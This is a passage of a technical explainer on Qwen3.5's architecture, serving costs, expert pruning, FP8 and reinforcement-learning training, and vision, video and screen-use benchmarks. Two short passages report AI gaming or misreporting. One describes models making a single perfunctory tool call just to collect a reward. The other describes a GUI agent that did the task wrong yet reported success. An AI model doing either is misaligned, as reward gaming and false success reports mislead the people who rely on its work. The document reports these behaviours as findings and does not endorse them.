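| 128 | 471 | 729 GB | 5.7 GB |
| 512 | 512 | 791 GB | 1.5 GB |

Real batches need somewhat fewer experts than this, because some are used more often than others, but a busy server still reads most of the model at every step. A dense 17-billion-parameter model would require reading about 34 gigabytes per step regardless of the number of requests. At 128 requests, Qwen3.5 requires roughly 21 times as much reading but only about the same amount of arithmetic. Batching is still worthwhile, as the last column shows, but Qwen3.5 needs much larger batches than a small dense model before reading weights becomes a minor part of the work.

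Measurements on smaller models support this account. *BASE* (Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri, 2026) limited how many different experts a batch could use in three mixture-of-experts models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B. The time per step rose almost exactly in line with the number of experts loaded. Loading only the experts that mattered most to the batch as a whole made Qwen3-30B-A3B 60% faster and reduced accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

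### Drafting several tokens at once

A model can also get more out of each reading of its weights by producing several tokens from it. Qwen trained the model for multi-token prediction, in which a small extra module learns to predict tokens beyond the next one. The card describes the module as "trained with multi-steps", which presumably means it was trained to make several predictions in a row.

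Serving software uses the module for speculative decoding. The module quickly drafts the next few tokens, and the full model then checks them all in one pass. Without a draft, the full model has to generate each token before starting on the next. The software keeps the draft up to the first token the full model rejects, and replaces that token with one from the full model. With the standard checking rule, a bad draft wastes time but doesn't make the answer worse.

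Suppose the module drafts three tokens and each has an 80% chance of acceptance if the ones before it were right. A pass then yields 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 2.95 tokens on average, including the one the full model always contributes. In a dense model, checking four positions takes little more memory traffic than writing one token, so the text could come out nearly three times as fast. In Qwen3.5, the four positions may use about 39 different routed experts per layer instead of 10. By the same arithmetic as for batches, a single user's server would read 76 gigabytes per pass instead of 33. The text would then come out about 1.3 times as fast, before counting drafting time.

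This would improve if neighbouring tokens shared experts, but *Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that such sharing saves time only when the model checks enough tokens together, and that the threshold depends on the GPU software. The best draft length therefore varies. Qwen's sample commands draft two tokens in one serving program and run three drafting steps in another. The card gives no acceptance rate, so the 80% here is an illustration.

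### Can some of the experts go?

Because the experts take up nearly all the memory, researchers have tried deleting some of them, a technique called pruning. Tseng and colleagues at Amazon's cloud division pruned Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a smaller model from the same family. They recorded which experts contributed most on sample tasks and which tended to work together, then removed the least useful ones without retraining the model. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, the model scored 50.2 with all its experts, 52.3 with a quarter removed, and 43.8 with half removed. Removing half the experts cut the weights from about 240 to 125 gigabytes.

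The coding result is encouraging, but the researchers had also used coding tasks to decide which experts to keep. Their broader tests reveal little about what else the model lost, because even the full 122B model scored only 26.7% on MMLU, barely better than guessing among four answers, probably because of a problem with the test set-up. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) offers some support from another kind of task. It cut a later Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from 512 to 384 experts per layer with no measurable loss on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The pruned model succeeded in 87 of 246 attempts, and the full model in 78.

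How many experts a model can lose depends partly on whether they duplicate one another. In *Is MoE Routing a Huffman Code?*, Tsao, Lin and Wang (2026) argue that most experts in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B are near-copies because load balancing forced tokens onto experts the model didn't need. But they compared experts only by the type of mathematical step at which they ran and how far into the solution it came, and experts that run at the same points can still compute different things. Their pruning results also weaken their claim. Removing the 10% of experts they judged most redundant lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 93.6% to 91.9%, but removing 20% lowered it to 75.7%. Tseng and colleagues removed 20% of the same model's experts by their own method, and it still scored 94.7%.

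Other studies find a good deal of specialisation. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Chen and Yao compared the 64 busiest experts in each layer for encyclopedia text with the 64 busiest for code. Only 16% were the same, fewer than the 25% expected by chance. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) found that individual experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B handle narrow subfields. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026), which studied other models, attributes such patterns to routers sending tokens with similar internal representations to similar experts, which need not amount to expertise in a subject. Under either explanation, pruning faces the same practical problem. Chen and Yao calculated that keeping the half of the experts most used for encyclopedia text would preserve only 38% of the routing for code.

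Images make pruning harder. Kim (2026), in *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models*, removed half the experts from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B after measuring their importance mainly on ordinary photographs. The score for reading charts fell from 85.3 to 69.6. When Kim added charts to the sample used to measure importance, the score fell only to 83.5. Anyone who prunes Qwen3.5 using text alone may therefore damage its vision without noticing.

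Running fewer experts while keeping them all also saves computation, but no memory. Chen and Yao ran five routed experts per token in Qwen3.5-397B-A17B instead of ten, which reduced the active parameters from about 17.3 to 13.6 billion. The MMLU score fell by 2.1 points, mostly because the routing weights of the five experts were scaled to sum to one, giving each expert more weight than it had in training. When Chen and Yao instead divided by the sum of the original ten experts' weights, the loss shrank to 0.55 points, too little to distinguish from chance on 2,000 questions.

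MMLU requires only a single-letter answer, though, and performance may drop more on harder tasks. In *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026), cutting Qwen3-30B-A3B from eight experts per token to five lowered its score by 0.4 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but by 6 points on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition.

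## How was it trained?

Alibaba trained Qwen3.5 in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, images and video. In post-training, it attempted tasks, many of them with tools, and Alibaba adjusted the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Alibaba attributes most of the post-training gains over Qwen3 to this method, called reinforcement learning.

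### Pretraining in 8-bit arithmetic

Alibaba Cloud describes the pretraining data only briefly in the launch post. Qwen3.5 was trained on many more visual and text tokens than Qwen3, with more Chinese, English, multilingual, scientific and reasoning material and stricter filtering. In its corporate announcement, Alibaba puts the total at "trillions of vision-language tokens". The model trained on text and images together from the start, an approach known as early fusion. Neither document explains what the filters removed.

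Developers usually train models in BF16, a 16-bit number format. Alibaba did much of the arithmetic for this model in FP8, which uses 8 bits. FP8 numbers take up less memory and recent GPUs multiply them faster, but the rounding is coarser. Between 1 and 2, the most common FP8 format for training has only eight values (1, 1.125, 1.25 and so on), while BF16 has 128. For example, 1.05 becomes 1 in FP8 and about 1.047 in BF16.

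Such errors can build up over 60 layers and a long training run. Alibaba Cloud says it used FP8 for the large matrix multiplications, the routing to experts and the activations, which are intermediate results stored until the weight updates have been calculated. Monitoring software kept sensitive layers in BF16. The company reports that this cut activation memory by about 50% and made training more than 10% faster. Halving the bits should save about that much memory. Recent NVIDIA GPUs can multiply FP8 numbers about twice as fast as BF16 numbers, so the gain in speed is modest. Much of the training time probably went on other work, such as moving data between GPUs.

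### Adding images without slowing down

A model of this size does not fit on one GPU, so developers spread its layers, its experts and the training examples over many. Qwen3.5's vision encoder is small enough to copy onto every GPU, but its language model is hundreds of times larger and has to be split up. If developers split both in the same way, the GPUs waste time exchanging small pieces of the encoder's work. The load is also uneven, because one example may contain a long video and the next only text.

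Alibaba therefore split the vision and language parts across GPUs separately and overlapped their calculations, so that GPUs waiting for one part could work on the other. Alibaba Cloud reports that training on a mix of text, images and video ran at nearly 100% of the speed of text-only training. But it does not give the share of images and video, and a small share would hardly slow training anyway.

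### How good was the model before post-training?

The result of pretraining is called a base model. Alibaba Cloud compared Qwen3.5's base model with four others on 18 tests, including these:

| Test | Qwen3-235B | GLM-4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Kimi K2 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.33 | 86.56 | 88.11 | 87.38 | 88.61 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 67.73 | 65.00 | 62.82 | 67.64 | 76.01 |
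| SuperGPQA (specialist knowledge) | 42.84 | 44.56 | 43.46 | 44.86 | 57.96 |
| KOR-Bench (reasoning with unfamiliar rules) | 50.80 | 52.80 | 54.00 | 53.84 | 54.08 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 71.84 | 61.84 | 64.40 | 71.50 | 74.14 |
| MultiPL-E (code in several languages) | 65.94 | 62.51 | 61.88 | 70.64 | 79.39 |
| SWE-agentless (repairing real software) | 31.77 | 29.23 | 34.67 | 28.54 | 43.26 |

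Qwen3.5 came first on 17 of the 18 tests and tied for first on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. By then, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 were no longer their makers' newest models.

The largest gains over Qwen3-235B are in specialist knowledge and code. The gain is only 3.3 points on KOR-Bench, which uses invented rules so that prior knowledge helps little. This pattern fits Alibaba's account of richer scientific data, but it would also fit a model that had seen more of the test questions during training.

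Alibaba Cloud also claims that the base model matches the trillion-parameter Qwen3-Max-Base, and The Decoder, an AI news site, repeated this in its launch report. The table does not include Qwen3-Max-Base, and the model's weights are closed, so outsiders cannot test the claim.

Alibaba's own test results for the finished models make it plausible that the base models of Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking are roughly equal. Qwen3.5 scores higher on three of four knowledge tests and lower on all five tests of competition mathematics and programming, by 2 to 3 points in each case. But this evidence is indirect, because the two models had different post-training, which could hide a gap between the base models or create the appearance of one.

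### An environment, an attempt and a reward

Reinforcement learning for agents needs an environment where the model can act and software can score the result. In *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026), the training-data company Mercor describes environments it used to train Qwen3.5-397B-A17B further. Each environment is a simulated company with dozens of documents, spreadsheets and slideshows, plus chat and email.

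Suppose the task in such an environment is to find which region's sales grew fastest and by how much. In one attempt, the model lists the files, opens two spreadsheets, runs a calculation and answers "North, 12%". The right answer is "North, 14%", because an email that the model never opened corrects one of the spreadsheets. If the grader gives half a point for the region and half for the percentage, this attempt scores 0.5.

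Changing the reward can reverse what the model learns from the same behaviour. The model attempts the same task several times, and a common training method compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If four attempts score 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, the average is 0.375. The attempt that missed the email scored 0.5, which is 0.125 above average, so training makes its tokens slightly more likely. An all-or-nothing grader would score the attempts 1, 0, 0 and 0. The same attempt would then be 0.25 below average, and training would make its tokens less likely.

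With all-or-nothing rewards, the model also learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails, because all the scores are equal. Surge AI trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on office-type tasks and found that only 16.8% of them produced any reward in four attempts. When it gave partial credit for each criterion met, the share rose to 82.7%. Alibaba has not said how it scored attempts or whether it compared groups of attempts in this way.

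### Why attempts go stale

Attempts differ greatly in length, ranging from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens in Mercor's training. If training has to wait for a whole batch, many GPUs sit idle until the longest attempt ends. Alibaba therefore used an asynchronous framework, in which one cluster of GPUs makes attempts while another trains on the finished ones and sends its new weights back to the first. The framework also includes a service that computes rewards and a scheduler with three buffers, according to The Decoder's description of the diagram in the launch post.

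The drawback is that attempts go stale. An attempt may begin with version 10 of the weights and reach the trainer when it is on version 13, so the model is trained on choices it might no longer make. Many training methods correct for this by comparing probabilities. If the old version gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the current one gives it 0.2, the token counts half as much. The correction becomes unreliable when the versions are far apart, so developers limit the age of attempts. Mercor's limit was three training steps. Alibaba Cloud says its framework also limits staleness, but gives no number.

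The two clusters can produce different results even with identical weights, because their software rounds numbers differently. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can change which experts run. If the experts ranked tenth and eleventh have almost equal scores, the model may use one during the attempt and the other during training. The trainer then adjusts an expert that wasn't used to choose the token. Verma reports that compressing one model's weights made it switch experts partway through attempts.

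Alibaba's remedy is rollout router replay (a "rollout" is an attempt). Usually with this technique, the software records which experts processed each token, and the trainer uses the same ones. This also helps with stale attempts, since a newer router might have chosen different experts.

Alibaba Cloud names a second technique, multi-turn rollout locking, without explaining it. Presumably it keeps something fixed, perhaps the version of the weights, while the model uses its tools over several turns. Mercor, by contrast, replaced the weights during attempts, so one attempt could contain tokens from several versions. It also found that the two clusters' probabilities stayed close without router replay. Neither technique seems essential, at least for a run of that size.

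According to Alibaba Cloud, the full set of methods, which includes FP8 and speculative decoding, made reinforcement learning 3 to 5 times as fast. The company does not name the system it compared against. If that system waits for every attempt to finish, it would be fairly easy to beat.

### Did more environments make the difference?

Alibaba Cloud attributes the post-training gains mainly to scaling up "virtually all RL tasks and environments we could conceive". It says the team made environments harder and more general instead of targeting particular benchmarks. Its evidence is a chart of the model's average rank on five agent benchmarks: BFCL-V4, VITA-Bench, DeepPlanning, Tool Decathlon and MCP-Mark. *Qwen3.5 Deep Dive*, by Old Zhang's AI Learning, describes a curve that climbs steadily and eventually passes Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

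An average rank is a poor measure of progress because it ignores the size of the gaps between models and depends on which models are compared. Among the six models in Alibaba's launch table, Qwen3.5 has a better average rank on these five tests than GPT-5.2 (2.6 against 3.0), but GPT-5.2 has a higher average score (49.4 against 48.3). The chart also omits TAU2-Bench, the only other general agent test in that table and the one where Qwen3.5 improved least over Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Most importantly, the post includes no comparison with a model trained for equally long in fewer environments, so the gains may come partly from longer training rather than from more environments.

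The number of environments is uncertain too. VentureBeat reported "15,000 distinct reinforcement learning training environments" without giving a source. The figure is not in the text of the launch post, though it may come from the chart. On launch day, a commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, wrote that Qwen had mentioned 15,000 environments and asked what they could all be. Another commenter repeated a rumour that developers make such environments from public code repositories, for instance by adding a bug to a program and rewarding the model when the program's tests pass again.

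In the launch post, Alibaba Cloud writes that its framework can "accommodate million-scale agent scaffolds and environments", which describes the system's capacity. In its model cards, Qwen describes reinforcement learning "scaled across million-agent environments", which sounds more like what it actually ran. Old Zhang's AI Learning restates this as millions of environments.

The two figures are compatible if the larger one is a count of copies or tasks. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) defines an environment as a set of rules that a computer can run, so a new task under the same rules does not count as a new environment. By that definition, 15,000 environments would provide about a million tasks if each had 67.

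Research on smaller models supports the idea that varied training environments help. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 20,000 programming problems. Spreading the problems over four kinds of environment instead of one improved its results in mathematics, which was not part of the training. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports better tool use as the number of environments rose from 50 to 75 to 85. The second increase brought a smaller gain, as would be expected from adding 10 environments rather than 25, though the paper describes this as diminishing returns.

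But training on more environments does not always give better results. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes training three small Qwen3.5 models and a Qwen3.6 model to work through a computer's command line. The researchers filtered an existing set of environments for quality and kept about 30% of them. On average, the gains from reinforcement learning were about twice as large as with the full set on one benchmark and 30% larger on another. This fits Alibaba's stated emphasis on difficulty and generality better than it fits the headline numbers.

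### What Alibaba has not disclosed

Alibaba has not published the number of training tokens. The closest it has come is Alibaba Cloud's statement that its FP8 system scales stably to "tens of trillions of tokens". The amount of computing is also unknown. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six operations per active parameter per token, so every 10 trillion tokens would require about 10²⁴ operations. This estimate excludes comparisons between tokens and all reinforcement learning.

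Alibaba also has not disclosed where the data came from or how much of it other AI models wrote. On launch day, one Hacker News commenter repeated a rumour that Chinese developers were training on the output of leading Western models. For reinforcement learning, Alibaba has not released the environments, the mix of tasks, the reward design or the length of training. Its launch post does not mention whether it first trained the model on examples of good answers, as developers usually do.

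*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a later paper from the Qwen team, gives some idea of the environments the team had available. It describes models that simulate environments by predicting, for example, what a terminal would print after a command. The team trained them on more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven areas: tool calls, web search, command lines, software engineering, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. Some of the recordings came from agent examples the team had accumulated during "routine model development". It is unclear from the paper's introduction which of these examples, if any, were used to train Qwen3.5.

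### Training it further

Other developers have since trained the model further. Mercor used reinforcement learning on 1,928 tasks from consulting, investment banking and corporate law, which raised the model's first-try success rate on a separate set of 480 such tasks from 16.11% to 27.29%. Most of the improvement remained when Mercor gave the model a very different set of tools, and its scores on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning did not fall.

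Mercor also found that results depend heavily on whether the environment works properly. Fixing faulty tools and the surrounding software raised the average reward of a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 22.74% to 28.69% before any training. Some tasks were hard to learn until Mercor replaced the software that compared files before and after an attempt. The company concludes that data matters more than the choice of algorithm. Mercor sells data, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its best single change to the algorithm added only 3.9 points, compared with 10 to 12 from training as a whole.

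Smaller Qwen3.5 models take much less compute to adapt. *Glasseek* (2026) describes turning the 9B model into a web research agent. Training on examples took about 240 GPU-hours, and reinforcement learning took another 1,536. The reinforcement learning ran for 100 steps, each with 16 questions and eight attempts per question. That makes 12,800 attempts, which took an average of about seven GPU-minutes each.

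## What can it do with images, video and computer screens?

Qwen3.5 can answer questions about images and videos, and it can operate a phone or computer from screenshots. In Alibaba's own tests of February 2026, it beat the leading US models on more than half of the image tests and came close to the best of them on most video tests. It also completed 62.2% of the tasks in a test of desktop computer use. This score was competitive at the time but is far below those of late 2026.

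### From pixels to tokens

The language model represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, so a picture must be converted into such lists before the model can use it. A separate neural network, the vision encoder, does most of the conversion. According to a sibling model's settings file on Hugging Face, the encoder cuts an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so a patch starts as 768 numbers. The encoder turns these into a list of 1,152 numbers and passes the lists for all the patches through 27 layers, where the patches exchange information. This allows a patch that shows only a dark curve to represent part of a wheel.

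A small network called the merger then combines each 2 × 2 block of patches into one visual token, a list of 4,096 numbers representing 32 × 32 pixels. The software inserts the visual tokens into the text where the user placed the image, and the language model processes them along with the words.

After slight resizing, a 1,920 × 1,080-pixel screenshot becomes a grid of 60 × 34 visual tokens, or 2,040 in all. These take up about as much of the context window as 1,500 English words. Keras' *Qwen3_5ImageConverter*, a documentation page for a software library that can run the model, gives default limits of 65,536 pixels (64 tokens) at minimum and 16,777,216 pixels (16,384 tokens) at maximum. The software enlarges images below the minimum.

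For video, the encoder takes two frames at a time, so each token covers a 32 × 32 square in both frames, or 2,048 pixels. Qwen equates 469,762,048 pixels of video with 224k tokens, which is also 2,048 pixels per token. This suggests that the 397B model uses the sibling's patch sizes.

Putting the tokens in a single row loses the layout of the image. In the screenshot, the 61st token is directly below the first in the image but 60 places after it in the row. The model therefore gives each visual token three position numbers, for time, height and width. The full-attention layers encode these by rotating pairs of entries in the queries and keys, as they do for text. Of the 32 pairs that rotate, 11 encode time, 11 height and 10 width.

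The pairs rotate at different speeds, and an earlier Qwen design gave each dimension its own block of speeds. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains that this hampered understanding of long videos, so Qwen3-VL mixed the speeds evenly among the three dimensions. Qwen3.5 does the same, but its DeltaNet layers have no rotation. They depend on token order and on any layout information that the encoder and the full-attention layers have already recorded.

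### What early fusion changes

Qwen3.5 has a vision encoder, though descriptions of it as "natively multimodal" have led some people to say it doesn't. Its model card gives its type as "Causal Language Model with Vision Encoder" and includes a command that leaves the encoder out for text-only use, which frees memory for the KV cache. hunted.space's product listing, *The 397B native multimodal agent with 17B active params*, praises the model for having "no glued-on vision adapters", but the merger is effectively an adapter.

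Some multimodal models have no separate encoder. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) compares several designs, including one in which one simple step turns patches into tokens and the language model does everything else. The designs with an encoder follow Kimi K3, a much newer Chinese model whose encoder has about 0.4 billion parameters. So large multimodal models were still using separate encoders well after Qwen3.5.

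The term "early fusion" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) uses it to mean that an encoder processes the image and the result joins the text before the language model starts. Alibaba uses it mainly to mean that training on images began at the start of pretraining.

With Qwen3-VL, Alibaba started from a finished Qwen3 text model and an existing vision encoder called SigLIP-2, and joined them in four stages:

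| Stage | What Alibaba trained | Training tokens | Longest input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The merger only | 67 billion | 8,192 |
| Multimodal training | The whole model | About 1 trillion | 8,192 |
| Long inputs | The whole model | About 1 trillion | 32,768 |
| Very long inputs | The whole model | 100 billion | 262,144 |

Training an existing text model to handle pictures can damage what it knows, because its weights already suit text. To protect the model's language skills, Alibaba kept text-only material in the training data and adjusted how much text and images each counted. Early fusion avoids the abrupt change because the weights never settle into a form that works only for text, but training is still divided between text and images.

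It is less clear whether the vision encoder was also trained alongside the language model from the beginning. It has the same dimensions as the SigLIP-2 encoder in the large Qwen3-VL models, so Alibaba may have started with a pretrained encoder again.

Qwen3.5 also has a simpler connection between the vision encoder and the language model. Qwen3-VL used a method called DeepStack, which took visual information from three levels of the encoder and added it to the first three layers of the language model. *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026), which applies both model families to questions about satellite images, notes that Qwen3.5 drops DeepStack. Visual information now enters only at the language model's input, and the model has to carry any details it needs through its later layers.

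Dropping DeepStack doesn't seem to have hurt Qwen3.5's vision. It scores higher than the largest Qwen3-VL on all 44 vision tests in the launch table. But it is a larger model with more training data and more reinforcement learning, and Alibaba has published no comparison that varies only the timing of the image training. The results therefore show that early fusion is compatible with good vision, but not whether it caused the higher scores.

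### How good is it with images?

The launch table has 27 tests, outside the video and screen-use groups, with scores for all three US models. Qwen3.5 came first on 16 of them and tied for first on one. Here is a selection, with figures from the launch post by Alibaba Cloud:

| Test | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (university-level questions with images) | 86.7 | 80.7 | 87.2 | 85.0 |
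| MathVision (competition mathematics with diagrams) | 83.0 | 74.3 | 86.6 | 88.6 |
| SimpleVQA (factual questions about images) | 55.8 | 65.7 | 73.2 | 67.1 |
| HallusionBench (misleading images and questions) | 65.2 | 64.1 | 68.6 | 71.4 |
| OmniDocBench 1.5 (converting document pages) | 85.7 | 87.7 | 88.5 | 90.8 |
| OCRBench (reading text in images) | 80.7 | 85.8 | 90.4 | 93.1 |
| CharXiv (reasoning about scientific charts) | 82.1 | 68.5 | 81.4 | 80.8 |
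| ERQA (reasoning about space for robots) | 59.8 | 46.8 | 70.5 | 67.5 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (specialist medical questions) | 73.3 | 63.6 | 76.0 | 70.0 |

Qwen3.5 does best when the image contains everything needed to answer the question. It leads on reading text, converting documents and solving problems from diagrams. One sample question on the model card shows four circles centred on the corners of a square. The two large circles touch each other and both small ones, and the model has to work out the ratio of the large radius to the small one (1 + √2, or about 2.4).

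Qwen3.5 does less well on questions that require knowledge beyond what the picture shows. Gemini 3 Pro is ahead by 6.1 points on SimpleVQA and 6.0 on MedXpertQA-MM. In February, there was good reason to try Qwen3.5 for digitising invoices, but Gemini would have been the better choice for identifying obscure landmarks.

Some of Qwen3.5's leads are small. On ZEROBench, a set of 100 very hard visual puzzles, it solved 12 and Gemini solved 10.

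Some of Qwen3.5's image scores depend on whether it can use tools. BabyVision tests basic visual skills that young children have, such as spotting differences and following lines. Qwen3.5's headline score of 52.3 beats Gemini's 49.7, but Qwen obtained it with a code interpreter. Without one, Qwen3.5 scored 43.3. On V\*, which asks about small details in large photographs, the interpreter raised the score from 91.1 to 95.8, both above Gemini's 88.0. Qwen does not say whether the rival models had tools.

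A code interpreter helps with vision because the model can write a few lines of code to crop and enlarge part of an image, then look at the result. Alibaba trained Qwen3-VL to do this in a loop of thinking, acting, examining the result and answering. It found that models tended to make a single perfunctory tool call to collect the reward, so it added another reward for making about as many calls as the task needed. People who download Qwen3.5 have to connect an interpreter themselves, so the BabyVision score without one, 43.3, is a better guide to the performance they will get at first.

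In one of Alibaba's demonstrations, as The Decoder describes it, the model receives a picture of a maze and writes a Python program that finds the shortest path from a red ball to a green one. The model has to recognise the maze, but the program does the searching. In another demonstration, the model combines an image and written instructions into a slide deck. Alibaba selected these examples, so they show that the model can do such things at least once, but not how often it fails.

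### Does a two-hour video fit?

In its corporate announcement, Alibaba says the model supports video "up to two hours" but doesn't say whether this applies to the downloadable weights, the hosted Qwen3.5-Plus or both.

For a two-hour video (7,200 seconds), the hosted model's window of 1 million tokens allows about 139 tokens per second of video. The software samples two frames per second by default, so each frame gets about 69 tokens. The open model's native window of 262,144 tokens allows about 36 tokens per second, or 18 per frame.

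Each token covers a square in two frames, so both frames in a second can share that second's tokens. The maximum frame sizes below are calculated on that basis for widescreen video, and leave no room for a question or an answer.

| Version | Context window | Tokens per second of video | Approximate frame size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights, native window | 262,144 | 36 | 257 × 145 pixels |
| Open weights, extended with YaRN | 1,010,000 | 140 | 505 × 284 pixels |
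| Qwen3.5-Plus | 1,000,000 | 139 | 503 × 283 pixels |

A two-hour video fits into the open model without extending its context window, but only with frames about the size of a thumbnail. That may be enough to follow who is in a scene and what they are doing, but it is far too small for reading the slides in a recorded lecture.

The open model's default settings allow even less. Qwen set a low limit on video size to keep text and still images efficient, and recommends raising it to 224k tokens for "hour-scale videos". If k stands for 1,024, that is 229,376 tokens. This leaves exactly 32,768 tokens of the native window, presumably because Qwen recommends that output length for most questions.

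There may be less room than that in practice. Qwen3-VL puts a text timestamp, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group of frames. If Qwen3.5 does the same for every pair of frames, a two-hour video at the default rate has 7,200 timestamps. At six tokens each, they add 43,200 tokens, and the video no longer fits.

The simplest solution is to sample fewer frames. At one frame every four seconds, the recommended limit allows frames of about 680 × 380 pixels, and the timestamps take up only a few thousand tokens. The model may miss anything that happens between frames. This matters little when summarising a lecture, but when searching two hours of security footage for a brief event, it would be better to split the video into shorter clips.

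Alibaba's claim therefore holds for both versions as a statement about how much video they can accept. How well they understand it is another matter. Alibaba reported these video scores at launch:

| Test | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMME, with subtitles | 86.0 | 77.6 | 88.4 | 87.5 |
| VideoMME, without subtitles | 85.8 | 81.4 | 87.7 | 83.7 |
| VideoMMMU (learning from lectures) | 85.9 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 84.7 |
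| MLVU (long videos of many kinds) | 85.6 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 86.7 |
| MVBench (movement and change in short clips) | 78.1 | 67.2 | 74.1 | 77.6 |
| LVBench (very long videos) | 73.7 | 57.3 | 76.2 | 75.5 |
| MMVU (expert-level questions) | 80.8 | 77.3 | 77.5 | 75.4 |

Qwen3.5 leads only on MLVU, but it is within a point of the leader on three other tests. It comes last of the four on MMVU, where specialist knowledge again matters. LVBench and MLVU are the most relevant to the two-hour claim because LVBench videos average more than an hour and MLVU's range from a few minutes to about two hours. Qwen3.5's largest video gain over Qwen3-VL was on LVBench, from 63.6 to 75.5. Alibaba doesn't break down either score by video length or say how many frames it used, so we can't tell from them how well the model handles two-hour videos.

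Subtitles raise Qwen3.5's VideoMME score by 3.8 points. The model has no audio encoder, so it can only take in speech as text. For a recorded meeting, a transcript would probably help more than extra frames.

In Alibaba's video demonstration, the model watches a traffic scene and uses the phase of the traffic lights to explain a driving decision. On LingoQA, a benchmark for this kind of question, Qwen3.5 scored 81.6 and the best US model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 78.8. Explaining a recorded decision is much easier than driving, which requires making the right decision in time.

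### Operating a computer from screenshots

A GUI agent works in the same kind of loop as other agents, but its tools are a mouse and keyboard, and it gets the results as pictures. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng, describes a task in the email program Thunderbird. The user wants the agent to switch the folder list to Tags view, hide the "Get Messages" button and close the program so that it saves the settings.

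The software around the model takes a screenshot and adds it to the context together with the request. The model reasons about what to do next, perhaps open the menu above the folder list, and writes an action, such as a click at position (500, 250). In NorthCUA's system, coordinates run from 0 to 1,000 in each direction whatever the screen size, so on a 1,920 × 1,080 pixel screen the software clicks 960 pixels from the left and 270 from the top. The software then takes a new screenshot, which shows the open menu, and the model chooses the next action.

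NorthCUA shows two attempts at this task by a model with 9 billion parameters. Both reached Tags view. One then unticked "Get Messages" in the menu, while the other hid the entire bar that contained the button. Both closed Thunderbird and reported success, but only the first passed the automatic check of the saved settings.

Long tasks also fill the context window. At 2,040 tokens per screenshot, 100 steps would take up 204,000 tokens, not counting reasoning. Scaffolds for GUI agents therefore usually remove older screenshots, and the model has to rely on its notes about what it has already done.

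Qwen reported results on three tests of this ability:

| Model | ScreenSpot Pro | OSWorld-Verified | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 65.6 | 62.2 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 62.0 | 38.1 | 63.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.7 | 66.3 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.7 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 38.2 | – |

ScreenSpot Pro tests a single step. The model gets a screenshot of professional software and a description of a control, and has to give a point on that control. By NorthCUA's measurements, 1,167 of the 1,581 controls are less than 32 pixels wide or high, which is the side length of the square covered by one of Qwen3.5's visual tokens. For these, the model has to work out the position from information inside the token.

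OSWorld-Verified tests whole tasks on a working Linux desktop, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. A program checks the resulting files or settings, so a model gets no credit for just claiming success. According to gentic.news, a site that tracks AI benchmarks, the test has 369 tasks and humans complete 72.4% of them. AndroidWorld is a similar test that uses apps on an Android phone. gentic.news' *State of AI · 2026* (2026) lists 116 tasks and what appears to be a human score of 80%.

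Claude Opus 4.5 scored 20 points below Qwen3.5 at finding controls (ScreenSpot Pro) but 4 points above it at finishing desktop tasks (OSWorld-Verified). Planning, checking and recovering from mistakes evidently matter at least as much as accurate clicking. Qwen3.5 also improved on Qwen3-VL by only 3.6 points on ScreenSpot Pro but by 24.1 on OSWorld-Verified. Better training for long tasks is a more likely cause than sharper vision.

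GPT-5.2's low score of 38.2 in Qwen's table is probably a poor measure of what OpenAI's models could do with better support. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces results that the OSWorld team has verified, lists the older GPT-5 at 62.6% when it ran inside Agent S3, a scaffold that also let it write code.

The number of steps allowed also has a large effect on scores. On the same leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Qwen doesn't state its step limit. Yutori's copy of the leaderboard, last updated on 7 August 2026, has no entry for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B among the models that work directly from the screen, although it lists Kimi K2.5 at 63.3%. NorthCUA includes the 62.2 in its comparison but takes the figure from Qwen.

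### What failing more than a third of the time means

The model scores 62.2% on OSWorld-Verified, failing about 140 of the 369 tasks. If failures are independent, it would complete three similar tasks in a row about 24% of the time.

This can happen even if the model is good at individual steps. If a task takes 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 97.7% of the time finishes about 62% of its tasks. Real agents can notice and undo some mistakes, but others can't be undone, such as sending an email or overwriting a file.

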